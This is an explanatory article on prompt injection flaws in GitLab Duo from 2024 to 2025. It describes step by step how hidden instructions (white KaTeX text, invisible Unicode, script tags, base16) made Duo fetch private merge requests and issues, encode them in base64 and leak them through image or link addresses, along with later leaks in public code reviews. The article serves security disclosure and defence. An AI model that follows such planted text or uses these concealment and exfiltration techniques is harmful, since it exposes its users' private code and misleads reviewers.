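# The 2025 GitLab Duo prompt injection that leaked private source code

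## What GitLab Duo is and how researchers first misled it in 2024

GitLab Duo is the AI assistant built into GitLab, a platform where teams store, review and release code. In May 2025 the security company Legit Security published *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, which described how text hidden in a GitLab project could make Duo read a user's private code and send it to an outsider. A researcher who uses the name joaxcar had already sent GitLab two reports, in March and April 2024, that together contained most of the elements of the 2025 attack.

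### Projects, issues and the assistant

A GitLab project holds a team's code and the discussion around it. Much of that discussion takes place in issues, which are tasks or bug reports with a description and a thread of comments. A developer who wants to change the code opens a merge request, which contains the proposed changes along with its own description and comments. Only members can read a private project, while anyone can read a public one, and strangers with a GitLab account can usually comment on a public project's issues and propose changes. Even in a public project, only authorised members can read confidential issues and internal comments on public issues.

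The Hacker News article *GitLab Duo Vulnerability Enabled Attackers to Hijack AI Responses with Hidden Prompts* (2025) dates Duo's launch to June 2023 and says it is built on Anthropic's Claude models. That is right for Duo Chat, the chat window, but Duo as a whole was a bundle of features running on several companies' models. DevClass, a trade publication, reported around the launch that GitLab was building on Google's Vertex AI platform. GitLab's manual for version 16.9, from early 2024, lists Claude 2 and a Google model for Chat, but only a Google model for the feature that summarises issue discussions. A slightly later manual lists Claude 2.1 for those summaries. joaxcar misled both features in spring 2024, so the model behind the summaries could have been Anthropic's or Google's.

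Chat arrived as a beta, or test version, on 16 November 2023, and GitLab (2023) promoted it partly as a quick way to digest long issues. A user could paste the link to an issue and ask for a summary. According to GitLab's developer manual for version 16.10, current around the time of joaxcar's first report, GitLab's servers then sent the question to the language model with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. GitLab had written this prompt, and it listed the tools available for gathering information. The model either answered at once or picked a tool, such as the one that reads issues. The tool's result went back to the model, which could then answer or request more information. Nothing in this loop tied the second lookup to the user's original question, so if the text of one issue led the model to request another, the software could fetch that one too.

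Duo works with the permissions of the person using it, so that, as Legit Security put it, "Duo can see everything the user can". GitLab had stated this as a goal for Chat in 2024, saying that it should eventually have access to every resource on GitLab that the user could open. This is sensible access control, since an assistant with a user's own rights should never show that user anything they couldn't already open. But the permission check only identifies the account making a request and can't establish whether the account's owner wanted the request made.

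In March 2024, GitLab's user manual limited Chat questions to groups (collections of projects under one owner) that had switched on experimental features, and the developer manual also required the user to be a member of the project. Under those rules, an attacker had to plant text in a public project to which the victim already belonged. According to GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems*, a guide to the current assistant, Chat can now also read public projects the user does not belong to, which would let an attacker plant text in a project of their own.

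Chat also did not always respect the limits on its user's access. On the same day as his first prompt injection report, joaxcar filed *GitLab Duo Chat can access issues and epics in SSO enforced groups* (2024). Some companies require their staff to log in through a central system, called single sign-on, before they can open a group's issues. joaxcar found that a group member who had skipped this login could not open an issue on the ordinary web page but could get Chat to print it. This was an access-control bug, which a programmer can fix by adding the missing check. Prompt injection is harder to fix because data can leak even when every check works as designed.

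### Indirect prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone slips instructions into the text that a language model processes, and the model follows them instead of the ones it was supposed to follow. The injection is indirect when the attacker plants the instructions in material that the model later reads on someone else's behalf. On GitLab, that material can be an issue, a comment, a merge request description or the code itself. GitLab's *Securing AI together* (2025) lists several of these places in its description of the problem.

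The attack works because a language model receives everything as one stream of text. When Chat prepares its answer about an issue, the stream contains GitLab's standing instructions, the user's question, and the issue's description and comments. GitLab's software keeps track of who wrote each part, but the model has to infer this from the text. Because its developers trained it to follow instructions, it may also follow a comment that reads like an instruction.

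Database designers solved a similar problem by letting programs send commands and data separately, so that a database never runs a customer's name as a command. Language models have no equally dependable separation. Developers can put labelled tags around untrusted text and ask the model to treat that text as data, as GitLab does in several Duo features. But the tags are themselves text, and training can't guarantee that the model will follow the request. GitLab acknowledges in its guide to these guardrails that they "do not eliminate all vulnerabilities".

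Combined with Duo's permissions, this gives a stranger an indirect route into a private project they cannot open. They can leave a comment in a public project and wait for someone with access to both projects to ask Duo about it.

### The March 2024 report: a private issue inside a link

joaxcar used this route in HackerOne report 2418620, *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat* (2024), which he filed on 15 March 2024. HackerOne is a service through which outside researchers report security flaws to companies, often for a reward. According to GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, HackerOne's staff examine a submission first, and a GitLab engineer then validates it and calculates a severity score, which helps to set the payment.

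joaxcar demonstrated two leaks. The simpler one stayed within a single public issue, to which the victim had added an internal comment containing a dummy access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The attacker could not see that comment. He posted an ordinary comment of his own beneath the same issue, with instructions to pull any secrets out of the discussion and put them into a web address. He wrapped it in a collapsible block with an empty title, so that a person scrolling past would see little of it. When the victim asked Chat about the issue, Chat read the whole thread, including both the internal comment and the attacker's, and replied with a link that appeared to lead to a full summary.

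The link exfiltrated the private data, meaning it moved the data to a place where the attacker could read it. Chat's answers used Markdown, a plain-text notation that software turns into HTML, the language of web pages. A Markdown link can display any text and hide the address behind it. This link's text offered a summary, but its address pointed to an outside website and had the token attached at the end. Clicking the link would send the full address to the website, whose owner could read the token in the server's records.

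His other leak crossed from one project into another and was the closer precursor to the 2025 attack. The planted comment named Chat's issue-reading tool and gave the address of an issue in a separate private project that the attacker wasn't authorized to access. Chat fetched that issue with the victim's permissions and put its description into the link. In joaxcar's recording, the description contained a mock administrator's token, which ended up in the address bar. The attacker had to know the private issue's address to include it in the comment. The victim also had to ask two questions, though joaxcar thought that splitting the instructions between two comments might get around that.

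He acknowledged that the attack needed "quite a bit of luck and user interaction". His instructions worked about one time in three, and the steps he wrote for GitLab's engineers include clearing the chat and starting again whenever no malicious link appeared. The victim also had to click the link. He marked the attack's complexity as high, and submitted it after other researchers had persuaded him that companies could do something about such injections.

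A one-in-three success rate is less of a problem for an attacker than for someone running a tool on purpose, because the attacker writes a comment once and leaves it for every project member who asks Chat about that issue. joaxcar also noted that the success of such an attack depends on the skill of the person writing the prompt, so his rate is weak evidence of what a more practised attacker could have managed. The need for a click was a greater obstacle, because it gave an alert user a last chance to notice that an internal summary had an outside address.

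joaxcar divided the problem in two. The first part was that Chat treated comments and descriptions as part of its instructions. He thought this hard to cure, because "this is how LLMs work", and left it to specialists. The other was that Chat would create links to any website at all, and that part GitLab could restrict with ordinary programming. He proposed three ways of doing so:

- stop displaying links that hide their address behind other words;
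- display links only when they lead to domains on an approved list;
- show a warning page before the user leaves for an outside site, as HackerOne itself does.

All three remedies act after the model has written its answer, so they work the same way however cleverly the attacker has phrased the instructions. Showing the full address or a warning still relies on the user to recognise a leak, and people click through warnings. An approved list is stronger because it takes the decision away from the user, but it works only if no site on the list lets an attacker collect the data. GitLab adopted a restriction of this type in 2025. None of the remedies would stop Chat from reading the private issue or giving the user a false answer. joaxcar claimed only that they would remove the worst of the risk, which seems fair given his demonstrations. Without the link, the token would have appeared only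 in the victim's chat window.

### The April 2024 report: instructions that people could not see

The collapsible block in the March attack hid its contents poorly, since anyone could open it. Four weeks later, on 12 April, joaxcar reported a much better way to hide text in HackerOne report 2459597, *AI features reads unsanitized content when handling descriptions and comments* (2024).

GitLab keeps the raw text of each comment and converts it to HTML for display. During the conversion, it removes dangerous elements, such as scripts that would otherwise run in the reader's browser. This step, called sanitisation, protects people well enough, but GitLab's AI features used the unsanitised text. joaxcar wrote a comment with one harmless sentence and put his instructions inside a script element. The page showed only the harmless sentence, while the AI also received the instructions.

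He tried this on "View Summary", the button that condenses the discussion under an issue, and his hidden text controlled the result almost every time. That is a much higher success rate than in March, probably in part because the model only had to print something, without fetching a second issue or fitting a secret into an address. He had it print the Markdown for an animated picture on an outside website. He seems to have meant it as a prank (one of his recordings is called "rick_roll"), and no private data went with it. Still, browsers load pictures without waiting for a click, and the attackers' image in 2025 would exploit that.

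An attacker did not need a GitLab account, because projects can use a feature called Service Desk, which provides an email address and turns each incoming message into an issue. joaxcar sent such an address an email with a bland visible description and hidden instructions for Chat. When the victim opened the resulting issue and asked Chat for a summary, Chat was supposed to reply that the user had to accept some terms before Duo could use their data, and to link to the attacker's page. This is phishing, but the request comes from GitLab's own assistant on GitLab's own website, so a user has little reason to suspect it.

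joaxcar proposed that "AI systems should summarize the information that the user is presented with." He accepted that injections would be hard to eliminate, and asked that they at least be visible. The model might still follow a planted comment under this rule, but a user who got a strange answer could find the cause in the issue, and the project's maintainers could see the comment and delete it.

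The rule is good but harder to satisfy than it looks. Feeding the AI sanitised text would have defeated the script trick, but sanitisation removes what is dangerous to a browser and can leave in text that a person could easily miss, such as the collapsible block from March. People also ask for summaries to avoid reading the thread, so an instruction in plain view halfway down a long discussion may reach the assistant without any person reading it.

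### How GitLab rated and fixed the two flaws

GitLab dealt with the April report first, releasing a fix on 25 September 2024, 166 days after joaxcar filed. GitLab (2024) rated the flaw, CVE-2024-4099, at 3.1 out of 10, or low. Tenable's *CVE-2024-4099* (2024), an entry in a security company's database, gives 5.3, or medium. Both scores assume that an attacker could tamper slightly with what users saw but could not read anything secret. GitLab also counted the attack as complex and dependent on some action by the victim, while the score in Tenable's entry assumes neither. joaxcar's results support GitLab on the need for a victim's action, because somebody had to ask for the summary, but high complexity is hard to reconcile with a hijack that succeeded almost every time. He had argued that tampering should be rated high, at least for the AI parts of the site, because their answers became completely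 unreliable.

The March flaw stayed open for much longer. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025) rates it medium, at 6.4, and lists affected versions back to 16.0, the release that introduced the first Duo features. GitLab announced the fix in a patch release that CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, dates to 12 February 2025, 334 days after the flaw was reported. GitLab's policy was to publish a flaw's details 30 days after fixing it, so outsiders should not yet have been able to read joaxcar's account of the private issue and the link on 12 February, when Legit Security sent GitLab its own report.

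## How the 2025 attack extracted private code

Omer Mayraz, a researcher at Legit Security, sent the report that GitLab received on 12 February. The Hacker News describes the company as an Israeli firm specialising in software supply chain security, the protection of the code and tools that companies use to build their products. Mayraz exploited the same weakness as joaxcar, Duo's tendency to treat a stranger's text as instructions, but his attack sent out private code without the victim clicking on anything.

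### Where Duo followed planted instructions

Mayraz first planted instructions for Duo in a source code file and was surprised to find that Duo followed them. He then hid instructions in merge request descriptions and comments, commit messages (the notes developers attach to each saved set of changes), and issue descriptions and comments. According to Legit Security, Duo responded to the hidden text in all of these places because it analysed everything on the page to give a useful answer.

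joaxcar had worked with issues. Merge requests are more useful to an attacker, since a single one brings along a description, commit messages and code, all written by whoever proposes the change. The planted text is there for Duo to read as soon as the merge request is open, before the maintainers have accepted anything. Maintainers also have an ordinary reason to ask Duo about a stranger's proposal, because reviewing merge requests is one of the jobs GitLab built it for.

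Instructions in plain view might still catch a maintainer's eye, so Mayraz concealed them in three ways:

- Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number, includes characters that most software does not display. A message spelled out in them takes up no visible space on the page, but the language model still receives it. In one test Mayraz hid such a message inside a web address in the source code.
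- Base16 writes each byte of data as two characters, using only digits and the letters A to F. The result is visible but looks like the long identifiers that are common in code, and a language model can decode it.
- KaTeX, a library that GitLab uses to display mathematical formulas, lets the writer choose a text colour. Mayraz used it to write white text on GitLab's white page.

By then GitLab had fixed the flaw behind joaxcar's script trick, but Mayraz's methods did not depend on it. White letters and invisible characters do not harm a browser, so a sanitiser does not need to remove them to protect it. They also expose a weakness in joaxcar's proposed rule that an AI should summarise only what the user is presented with, because GitLab did present the white text to the user, who couldn't see it. A stricter rule would have to compare the model's input with what a person can read, which is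 much harder for software to check.

### Harm without a leak

An attacker who controls Duo's answer can do damage without extracting any data. In one of Mayraz's tests, a hidden instruction made Duo include a malicious JavaScript package in the code it recommended. Packages are ready-made software that developers download and build into their own, often without reading the code. A developer who accepted the suggestion could then run the attacker's code.

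Mayraz also had Duo present a malicious link as safe, so that a user who clicked it would reach a fake login page. joaxcar had attempted much the same thing through email in April 2024. Mayraz put the instructions in source code, where a developer is even less likely to expect a message addressed to the assistant.

Legit Security says Duo could also describe a malicious merge request as safe and mislead reviewers. The company gives worked examples of the package and the link but only mentions this possibility. It is still plausible and suits an attacker well, because the person who writes the harmful change also writes the text that instructs Duo how to describe it. A reviewer who reads the code closely could still catch the problem, so the danger is greatest in teams that let Duo's assessment replace part of that reading.

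### How part of an answer became part of the page

The leak depended on how Duo Chat displayed its answers. A language model produces an answer in small pieces, and Duo Chat showed them as they arrived, a technique called streaming. Mayraz noticed that the style of one word, "initialization", changed while an answer was still coming in. He concluded that the browser was turning Markdown into HTML before it had the whole answer.

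GitLab's *feat(DuoChat): Add default markdown renderer for streaming messages*, a merge request for Duo's own code, describes this design. The browser converted each message while it streamed, and GitLab's servers supplied a properly rendered version once it was complete. GitLab's developers had already run into a harmless form of the problem. Markdown uses special characters to mark where a block of code begins and ends, and until the closing mark arrived, a comment inside the block could appear as a large heading. The converter they adopted treats an unfinished block as code up to the end of the available text. This fixes the headings but doesn't address HTML outside a code block.

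Mayraz could already get Duo to write misleading links. He then tried to get it to put raw HTML in a link's visible label. After testing various wordings, he found one that made the browser treat the HTML in Duo's answer as part of GitLab's page. This is HTML injection, in which an attacker's text becomes a working element of a page, such as an image or a form.

The most serious use of HTML injection is usually cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker inserts a script that runs in the victim's browser with the victim's logged-in access to the site. This failed here because GitLab passed Duo's answers through DOMPurify, a widely used sanitiser from the security company Cure53. DOMPurify removes scripts but by default allows images, forms and links. In the source code of *DOMPurify 3.2.4*, the list of permitted elements includes all three but not the script element. The code also permits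 the attributes that set an image's address, a link's destination and where a form sends its data.

DOMPurify worked as intended. Its manual, Cure53's *DOMPurify*, states that it is meant to prevent XSS. In the manual's first example, the sanitiser removes a script attached to an image tag but keeps the image and its address. It checks only the type of address, so it allows ordinary web addresses, regardless of who owns the website, and rejects ones that contain a script. This default is reasonable for most sites, since web pages routinely load images from elsewhere, but it is a poor one for a chat window that can display private data and whose contents a stranger can influence. The manual explains how to permit fewer elements, so GitLab could have blocked images in Duo's answers without replacing the sanitiser.

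It is less clear how much streaming contributed. Legit Security suggests at one point that the browser might interpret HTML before proper sanitisation begins, and Simon Willison, a software developer who wrote about the attack on his blog, describes a streaming bug that could bypass the filter. But Legit Security also credits DOMPurify with stopping scripts, which it could not have done if the answer had bypassed it. DOMPurify would have let the image through anyway, because it was on the permitted list. Most likely, streaming led the browser software to treat the planted tag as HTML instead of ordinary text, and DOMPurify then inspected the tag and let it pass. Streaming may also have made GitLab's final, server-rendered version irrelevant, because removing an image from the page cannot undo a request the browser has already made.

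### Sending code out in an image address

For the main demonstration, Mayraz hid his instructions in the source code of a merge request in a public project. (The Hacker News places them in the merge request's description, which is where Legit Security puts them in a hypothetical scenario later in its account.) The victim then asked Duo a routine question about an HTML file there, and the attack ran as follows:

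1. Duo read the file, including the hidden instructions.
2. Using the victim's permissions, it fetched a merge request from a private project.
3. It encoded the code changes from that merge request in base64 and attached the result to the address of an outside website.
4. It placed an image tag with this address in its answer.
5. The victim's browser tried to load the image and, in doing so, sent the whole address to the website.

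The attack looked up the private merge request through a normal Duo feature. According to GitLab's documentation, users could ask Duo about a particular merge request without having its page open. The planted text, which Simon Willison reproduces, named the tool for reading merge requests and gave the exact address of the one to fetch. A year earlier, joaxcar's comment had similarly named the tool for reading issues.

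The attack used Base64 to put the code in a web address, because program code is full of spaces, quotation marks and line breaks that can cut an address short or garble it. Base64 rewrites data using 64 safe symbols, mostly letters and digits. It takes three bytes at a time, which is 24 bits, and divides them into four groups of six bits. Each group is a number from 0 to 63 and has its own symbol. Suppose the private code were "key=42". The first three bytes, "key", give the numbers 26, 54, 21 and 57, which stand for "a", "2", "V" and "5". The other three, "=42", become "PTQy". The browser would then request an image called "a2V5PTQy" from the attacker's website.

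Base64 has no key or password, so whoever runs the receiving server can copy those eight characters from its records and turn them back into "key=42" with a tool found on almost any computer. The server receives the data in the request itself, so no picture has to exist at the address. Mayraz decoded the request from his demonstration and recovered the changes from the private project.

The victim had to do nothing after asking Duo a question, so even a careful user had no chance to inspect the image's address before the browser requested it, as they could with the link in joaxcar's March 2024 attack. By the time the victim could notice anything odd in the answer, such as a broken-image icon, the code was already being sent.

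The amount of code one request could carry was limited. The demonstrated attack copied only the changes in one merge request, though these include the full contents of any new file. The planted text also asked Duo to encode the code in base64. The language model probably wrote out the base64 itself, which would have made errors more likely in a long file. Legit Security does not say how much code it recovered or whether the copy was complete.

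### What the attacker needed

The victim had to ask Duo about the content containing the planted text, because opening the page did nothing by itself. The victim's account also needed access to the private project. Someone who maintains a company's open-source project and also works on its private code would meet both conditions during an ordinary day.

The attacker had to know or guess the address of the private merge request. In the demonstration, Duo did not search for interesting projects by itself. The address consists of the owner's name, the project's name and a number. GitLab numbers each project's merge requests in order, so the number is easy to guess. The project's name is harder to guess, but a former employee or contractor might remember it, and a stranger might find it in public documentation or try an obvious name. Mayraz did not have to find the name, because the private project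 in his planted text was under an account in his own name.

The demonstration exposed that project's code, which was for an iOS app. Legit Security's opening summary also lists confidential reports of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers could exploit before a fix exists, among the things an attacker could steal. The company later says that its main demonstration concerned source code and that the same technique could be used on confidential issues. It describes a hypothetical case in which a GitLab employee opens a private issue about a new flaw and later asks Duo about a public project containing planted text, but it reports no test of this.

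The inference is still a good one, because joaxcar had already made Duo read a private issue and put its contents into a link, and Mayraz showed that Duo could send private text out through an image. Combining the two requires no new kind of access, unless GitLab had restricted the issue-reading tool in the meantime. A confidential issue's address would often be easier to guess, too, because in a public project it differs from those of public issues only in its number.

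Mayraz writes that his wording for the HTML injection triggered the flaw "reliably", but he gives no success rate or number of attempts for that step or for the whole sequence, so it is unknown how often the attack worked. Legit Security sells security products and ends its account with an invitation to request a demonstration of them, so it had a commercial reason to make the findings sound alarming. This is a reason for caution about the untested scenarios, but it casts little doubt on the central result, because the company showed the request that left the browser and the code it contained, and GitLab confirmed the HTML injection and changed Duo to prevent it.

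### The five OWASP categories

Legit Security says the attack demonstrates five of the ten risks on OWASP's 2025 list for applications built on language models. OWASP is a non-profit organisation that catalogues common security risks in software. The list's entries are broad categories, so the five labels do not mean that Duo had five separate bugs.

| OWASP category (2025) | What Legit Security applied it to | Fit |
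|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Planted instructions that changed Duo's answers | Good |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | The leak of private source code | Good |
| LLM05 Improper Output Handling | HTML in Duo's answers that the browser treated as active | Very good |
| LLM08 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hiding the instructions from people | Poor |
| LLM09 Misinformation | Unsafe code and links that Duo recommended | Partial |

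The attack most closely matches OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, which covers software that passes on a model's output without checking it properly. In one of its scenarios, which closely resembles the Duo attack, a summarising tool follows instructions planted in a web page, encodes private data and sends it to an attacker's server.

OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers risks in systems that use embeddings, which are lists of numbers, also called vectors, that represent the meaning of a text. Many AI systems use them to find relevant passages in a large collection, and one risk is that an attacker could reconstruct the original text from its numbers. Nothing in Mayraz's account involves embeddings. Duo found the planted text in the material the victim asked about, and it found the private code at an address it had been given. Legit Security may have chosen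 the LLM08 label because, in the entry's first scenario, a job applicant hides instructions in white text in a CV. But that CV goes into a retrieval system, and the white text is only the means of deceiving it. Hidden instructions belong more naturally under prompt injection.

OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* mainly covers models that make things up and users who trust them too much. Duo's bad advice had a different cause, because it came from an attacker's deliberate instructions. The category still describes how the harm occurs, since a malicious package is dangerous only if a developer trusts the recommendation. The entry also discusses coding assistants that lead developers to install malicious packages.

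Legit Security left out LLM06, Excessive Agency, which covers the risks of letting a model call functions and take actions. LLM06 would have fit the attack better than LLM08, because the leak required Duo to look up a private merge request that the victim had never mentioned.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security software company, reports that improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, though its scope grew. The entry now explicitly includes programs that automatically load outside resources mentioned in a model's output, which is how the code left the victim's browser in Mayraz's demonstration.

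## GitLab's fix and the dispute over what it fixed

Legit Security published its account on 22 May 2025, 99 days after reporting the flaw, and wrote that the attack no longer worked. GitLab had stopped it by limiting the websites that Duo's answers could link to or load images from. The change did not stop Duo from following a stranger's instructions, and news reports differed on whether GitLab considered that a security problem.

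### The check on outside addresses

GitLab made the change in merge request duo-ui!52, titled *fix: add frontend duo link sanitization*. The duo-ui project is the package of interface components behind the Duo Chat window. According to the merge request's description, the new code checks the links in an answer before the browser displays them.

The code compares each link's destination with a short list of trusted addresses. GitLab's (2025) record of the release lists these as docs.gitlab.com, which holds the company's manuals, and the address of the GitLab installation itself. That address varies because many organisations run GitLab on their own servers, which GitLab calls self-managed installations. The developer also added gitlab.com to the list temporarily, until GitLab's main program could pass the chat window the identity of its installation.

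The description mentions only links, but Mayraz's attack used an image. Legit Security says the change also stops Duo from displaying images and forms that point to outside domains. Willison writes that links and images can now refer only to trusted domains. He names a function in the new code that handles relative addresses, which omit the website's name because they lead to another page on the same site. Judging by its name, the function accepts a relative address only if no other web address is embedded in it, which would block one way of disguising an outside destination.

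After this change, a planted instruction might still make Duo fetch a private merge request, encode it and write an image tag, but the browser would not contact the attacker's server.

The protection depends on what an attacker can do at the trusted addresses. Ordinary users cannot read gitlab.com's server records, so sending stolen code there in an image request would not help an attacker. But anyone can create a public project on gitlab.com, and Duo could still link to it. The stopgap entry also meant that a company running GitLab on its own servers had to trust a site outside its control, although any code leaked there would have reached GitLab, not the attacker.

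### A test that resembles the March 2024 report

The description of duo-ui!52 includes six sets of test prompts. Five check how Duo Chat displays links in different notations, including links inside code blocks and badly formed ones. The other tells Duo to read an issue with its issue-reading tool and put the contents into a link to an outside website. Its wording almost exactly matches the text joaxcar planted in March 2024, including the example website and the placeholder for the stolen text, so the developer very likely copied it from joaxcar's report. None of the tests involves an image or a form, though a developer working only from Mayraz's attack might have included one.

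GitLab therefore probably meant the change at least partly as an answer to joaxcar, who had already proposed an approved list of domains and whose report was 388 days old when the corrected package came out. One complication is that GitLab had declared the flaw he reported "now mitigated" on 12 February 2025, the day Legit Security sent its report, without explaining how. If the February release had already blocked links to outside websites, much of duo-ui!52 would have been unnecessary. The earlier fix may instead have restricted the lookup of private issues, with duo-ui!52 adding a second barrier. Alternatively, the developer may have reused a known attack simply because it was a convenient test.

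If the developer opened duo-ui!52 before 12 February, GitLab was already working on the filter when Mayraz's report arrived. The merge request's number gives only a rough idea of when it was opened. GitLab (2025) released changes from merge requests 103 and 105 in the same project on 31 March, so number 52 must have been opened before then, but that could have been before or after 12 February.

### When the fix reached users

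GitLab released the corrected package, duo-ui 8.12.0, on 7 April, 54 days after Legit Security's report. GitLab's main program had to adopt the new package before the fix could protect anyone.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 February | Legit Security reports the flaw |
| 7 April | GitLab releases duo-ui 8.12.0, which contains the fix |
| 17 April | GitLab releases version 17.11 of its main program |
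| 24 April or later | The main program moves from duo-ui 8.10.0 to 8.14.0 |
| 15 May | GitLab releases version 18.0 of its main program |
| 22 May | Legit Security publishes its account |

An automated merge request moved the main program from duo-ui 8.10.0 straight to 8.14.0, skipping 8.12.0. Version 8.14.0 came out after two smaller releases dated 24 April, so unless GitLab added the fix by some other route, the main program did not contain it until at least 71 days after the report. A later update started from version 8.14.1, so the main program had the fix by then. That update probably came before GitLab released duo-ui 8.16.1 on 21 May, since the automated tool would otherwise have offered the newer version.

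Neither GitLab nor Legit Security says when the fix reached GitLab.com, the public site that GitLab runs. The package versions suggest some time between 24 April and 21 May. For self-managed installations, version 17.11, released on 17 April, apparently came too early to include the fix, so version 18.0, released on 15 May, was probably the first monthly release with it. If so, administrators had one week to upgrade before Legit Security described the attack publicly.

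They would have had trouble learning this from the coverage. Legit Security named duo-ui!52 but no version of the main program, and Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* noted that GitLab had not disclosed whether version 18 addressed the security problems.

### Conflicting accounts of GitLab's position

Techzine also reported that GitLab had not addressed the other prompt injection risks and had told Legit Security that they were not a security issue because they did not directly lead to unauthorised access or code execution. CSO Online's *Prompt injection flaws in GitLab Duo highlights risks in AI assistants* gave the same reason and said that the scenarios without HTML "remain unpatched".

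The version of Legit Security's account online in September 2025 contradicts this. The company writes there that GitLab acknowledged the prompt injection as a security issue and confirmed that it had fixed both that and the HTML injection. *GitLab Vulnerability 'Highlights the Double-Edged Nature of AI Assistants'* (Abdullahi, 2025) also reported on 27 May that GitLab had confirmed both flaws. The Hacker News wrote only that GitLab had addressed "the issues" and did not mention a disagreement.

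Legit Security probably revised its text around the time of publication. CSO Online quotes the researchers as crediting GitLab with patching the HTML injection, but that sentence is missing from the September version, whose conclusion credits GitLab with patching both flaws. The Hacker News was already quoting from that newer conclusion on 23 May, so any revision happened within about a day, unless the company gave journalists different texts. GitLab might have changed its position, or it might have objected to how Legit Security described it. None of these articles quotes GitLab directly, and both versions of its position seem to come from Legit Security.

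GitLab's handling of other reports gives some idea of its policy. In 2024 it fixed a prompt injection in a feature called "Resolve Vulnerability" that let an attacker run commands in a victim's pipeline, the automated steps that build and test code. That clearly meets the standard of direct code execution. But GitLab also issued a CVE number, a public identifier for a security flaw, after joaxcar's April 2024 report of a flaw that exposed no private data but could hide planted instructions. Mayraz's white text and invisible characters also hid instructions, so dismissing them entirely would have been inconsistent. GitLab could still have distinguished the cases, because joaxcar had found a specific programming mistake that its developers could correct, the use of unsanitised text.

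In January 2026, GitLab updated its bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. GitLab (2026) excluded "standalone prompt injection" but said an injection might qualify if it led to "harm beyond its security boundary". This resembles the position that CSO Online and Techzine described, which makes their reports more believable. It does not prove them right about May 2025, since a company can treat something as a security problem without paying for every example of it. In July 2025, for instance, GitLab said its security response team had worked with the firm Persistent Security on a prompt injection issue and put protections in place before releasing a test version of its new agent platform.

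GitLab seems to have accepted the report as a security matter and broken the sequence of steps that leaked the code, but the claim that it fully fixed both flaws is hard to accept. The only patch Legit Security describes acts on Duo's finished answer, so it cannot prevent the model from following planted text.

### The harms that the fix left in place

Blocking outside addresses stops the leak through an image, as well as the leak through a link that joaxcar demonstrated in 2024. It also makes phishing harder, because Duo can no longer give the user a working link to a fake login page on the attacker's website.

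A filter for links and images cannot block the name of a malicious package, because the name is ordinary text inside suggested code. The filter also cannot detect a false assurance that a merge request is safe, because the assurance looks the same whether Duo reviewed the code or followed instructions from the person who wrote the code.

The position attributed to GitLab has some merit as a way to limit what a bounty programme pays for. A bad suggestion or false assurance gives an attacker no access until a person acts on it. Developers should check a language model's suggestions anyway, because models make mistakes even without an attacker. A company can also add a missing filter and close the report, but it could receive endless variations on a planted instruction and have no complete fix for any of them.

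They are weaker reasons for saying that no security issue exists. Duo is unlikely to recommend a particular attacker's package by accident, but a planted instruction can make it do so. Maintainers may also ask Duo about a stranger's merge request because they do not yet trust it, and the attack lets the stranger control Duo's answer. If maintainers must check everything themselves, they have much less reason to ask Duo.

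A flaw also usually still counts as a vulnerability when the attack depends on someone taking an action. In the same February 2025 release that addressed joaxcar's report, GitLab rated a cross-site scripting flaw 8.7 out of 10, although the score assumed some action by the victim. Such an attack usually requires less of the victim than accepting and running suggested code, which is a reason to give Duo's bad advice a lower severity score. But if an outsider can secretly control the advice that developers get from their company's own tool, that is still a security flaw.

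GitLab's scoring of joaxcar's March 2024 flaw also suggests that the company was concerned about more than leaked data. According to the GCVE database, a public catalogue of security flaws, GitLab rated the possible damage to integrity, meaning the attacker's ability to tamper with information, as high. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it as none and counted only the loss of confidentiality. GitLab did not explain its rating. Legit Security's account of the 2025 flaw gives no CVE number or severity score, so it does not show how GitLab classified Mayraz's findings.

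### Press and OECD accounts of the harm

Some coverage made the attack sound broader than the demonstration. CSO Online suggested that image, form and link tags could carry JavaScript, although DOMPurify had blocked scripts in Duo's answers. Abdullahi wrote that the flaw had allowed attackers to leak undisclosed vulnerabilities from private projects, but Legit Security had presented this as a scenario, not a test result. Techzine described the problem too narrowly when it wrote that it had little to do with AI, which is fair for the HTML injection but not for the prompt injection that led to it.

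The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. The monitor's entry, *GitLab Duo AI Vulnerability Exposes Source Code and Confidential Data*, classifies the case as an "AI incident" and says it directly caused significant harm, including the loss of private code and confidential vulnerability data. An AI system generated this explanation, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view.

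The monitor's classification is hard to justify. The leaked code came from a project under Mayraz's own account, and the loss of vulnerability data was hypothetical. None of these accounts reports that criminals used the attack. The monitor also has a category for hazards, which is a much better fit for a demonstration of what an attacker could have done.

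## Later leaks and the risk of giving an assistant its user's access

On 16 May 2025, six days before Legit Security published its account, a researcher who uses the name rogerace told GitLab that Duo could leak private text with no attacker involved. Two weeks later he reported a way for an attacker to cause such a leak. Both leaks appeared in the code reviews that Duo posts on GitLab's own pages.

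### Reviews that outsiders could read

A developer can ask Duo to review a merge request by mentioning Duo in a comment. Duo posts its review in the same discussion, where everyone who can open the merge request can read it. In *Internal Note Leak From Gitlab Duo When Review Merge Request*, rogerace (2025) describes testing this in a public project. He added an internal comment warning that the merge request was malicious, then asked Duo for a review. Duo repeated the warning in its review, which he could read without logging in.

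This happened only sometimes. According to rogerace, it could happen when the internal comment seemed important or the user asked Duo to summarise the comments. He was unsure whether to blame GitLab or a "careless" user, but he found no warning in GitLab's manual for the feature. Most of the fault seems to be GitLab's, since the user had done only what the manual described.

Duo could read the internal comment because the user who asked for the review could read it. In Duo Chat, that user is also the only person who sees the answer. But anyone can read a review in a public project, and nothing reliably kept Duo from including text that the public was not allowed to see.

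The second report, *Invisible Prompt Injection Can Manipulate GitlabDuo Review for Merge Request* (rogerace, 2025), described a leak that, unlike the first, involved an attacker. Developers often paste the address of a confidential issue into a merge request discussion. Outsiders see only the address, but Duo can look up the issue's title when an authorised user asks for a review. rogerace had found that any comment above the user's request could influence the review, so he posted one telling Duo to include the titles of any issues mentioned. Duo then put the confidential title in its public review. In his tests without the planted comment, Duo at most reminded people to check the address.

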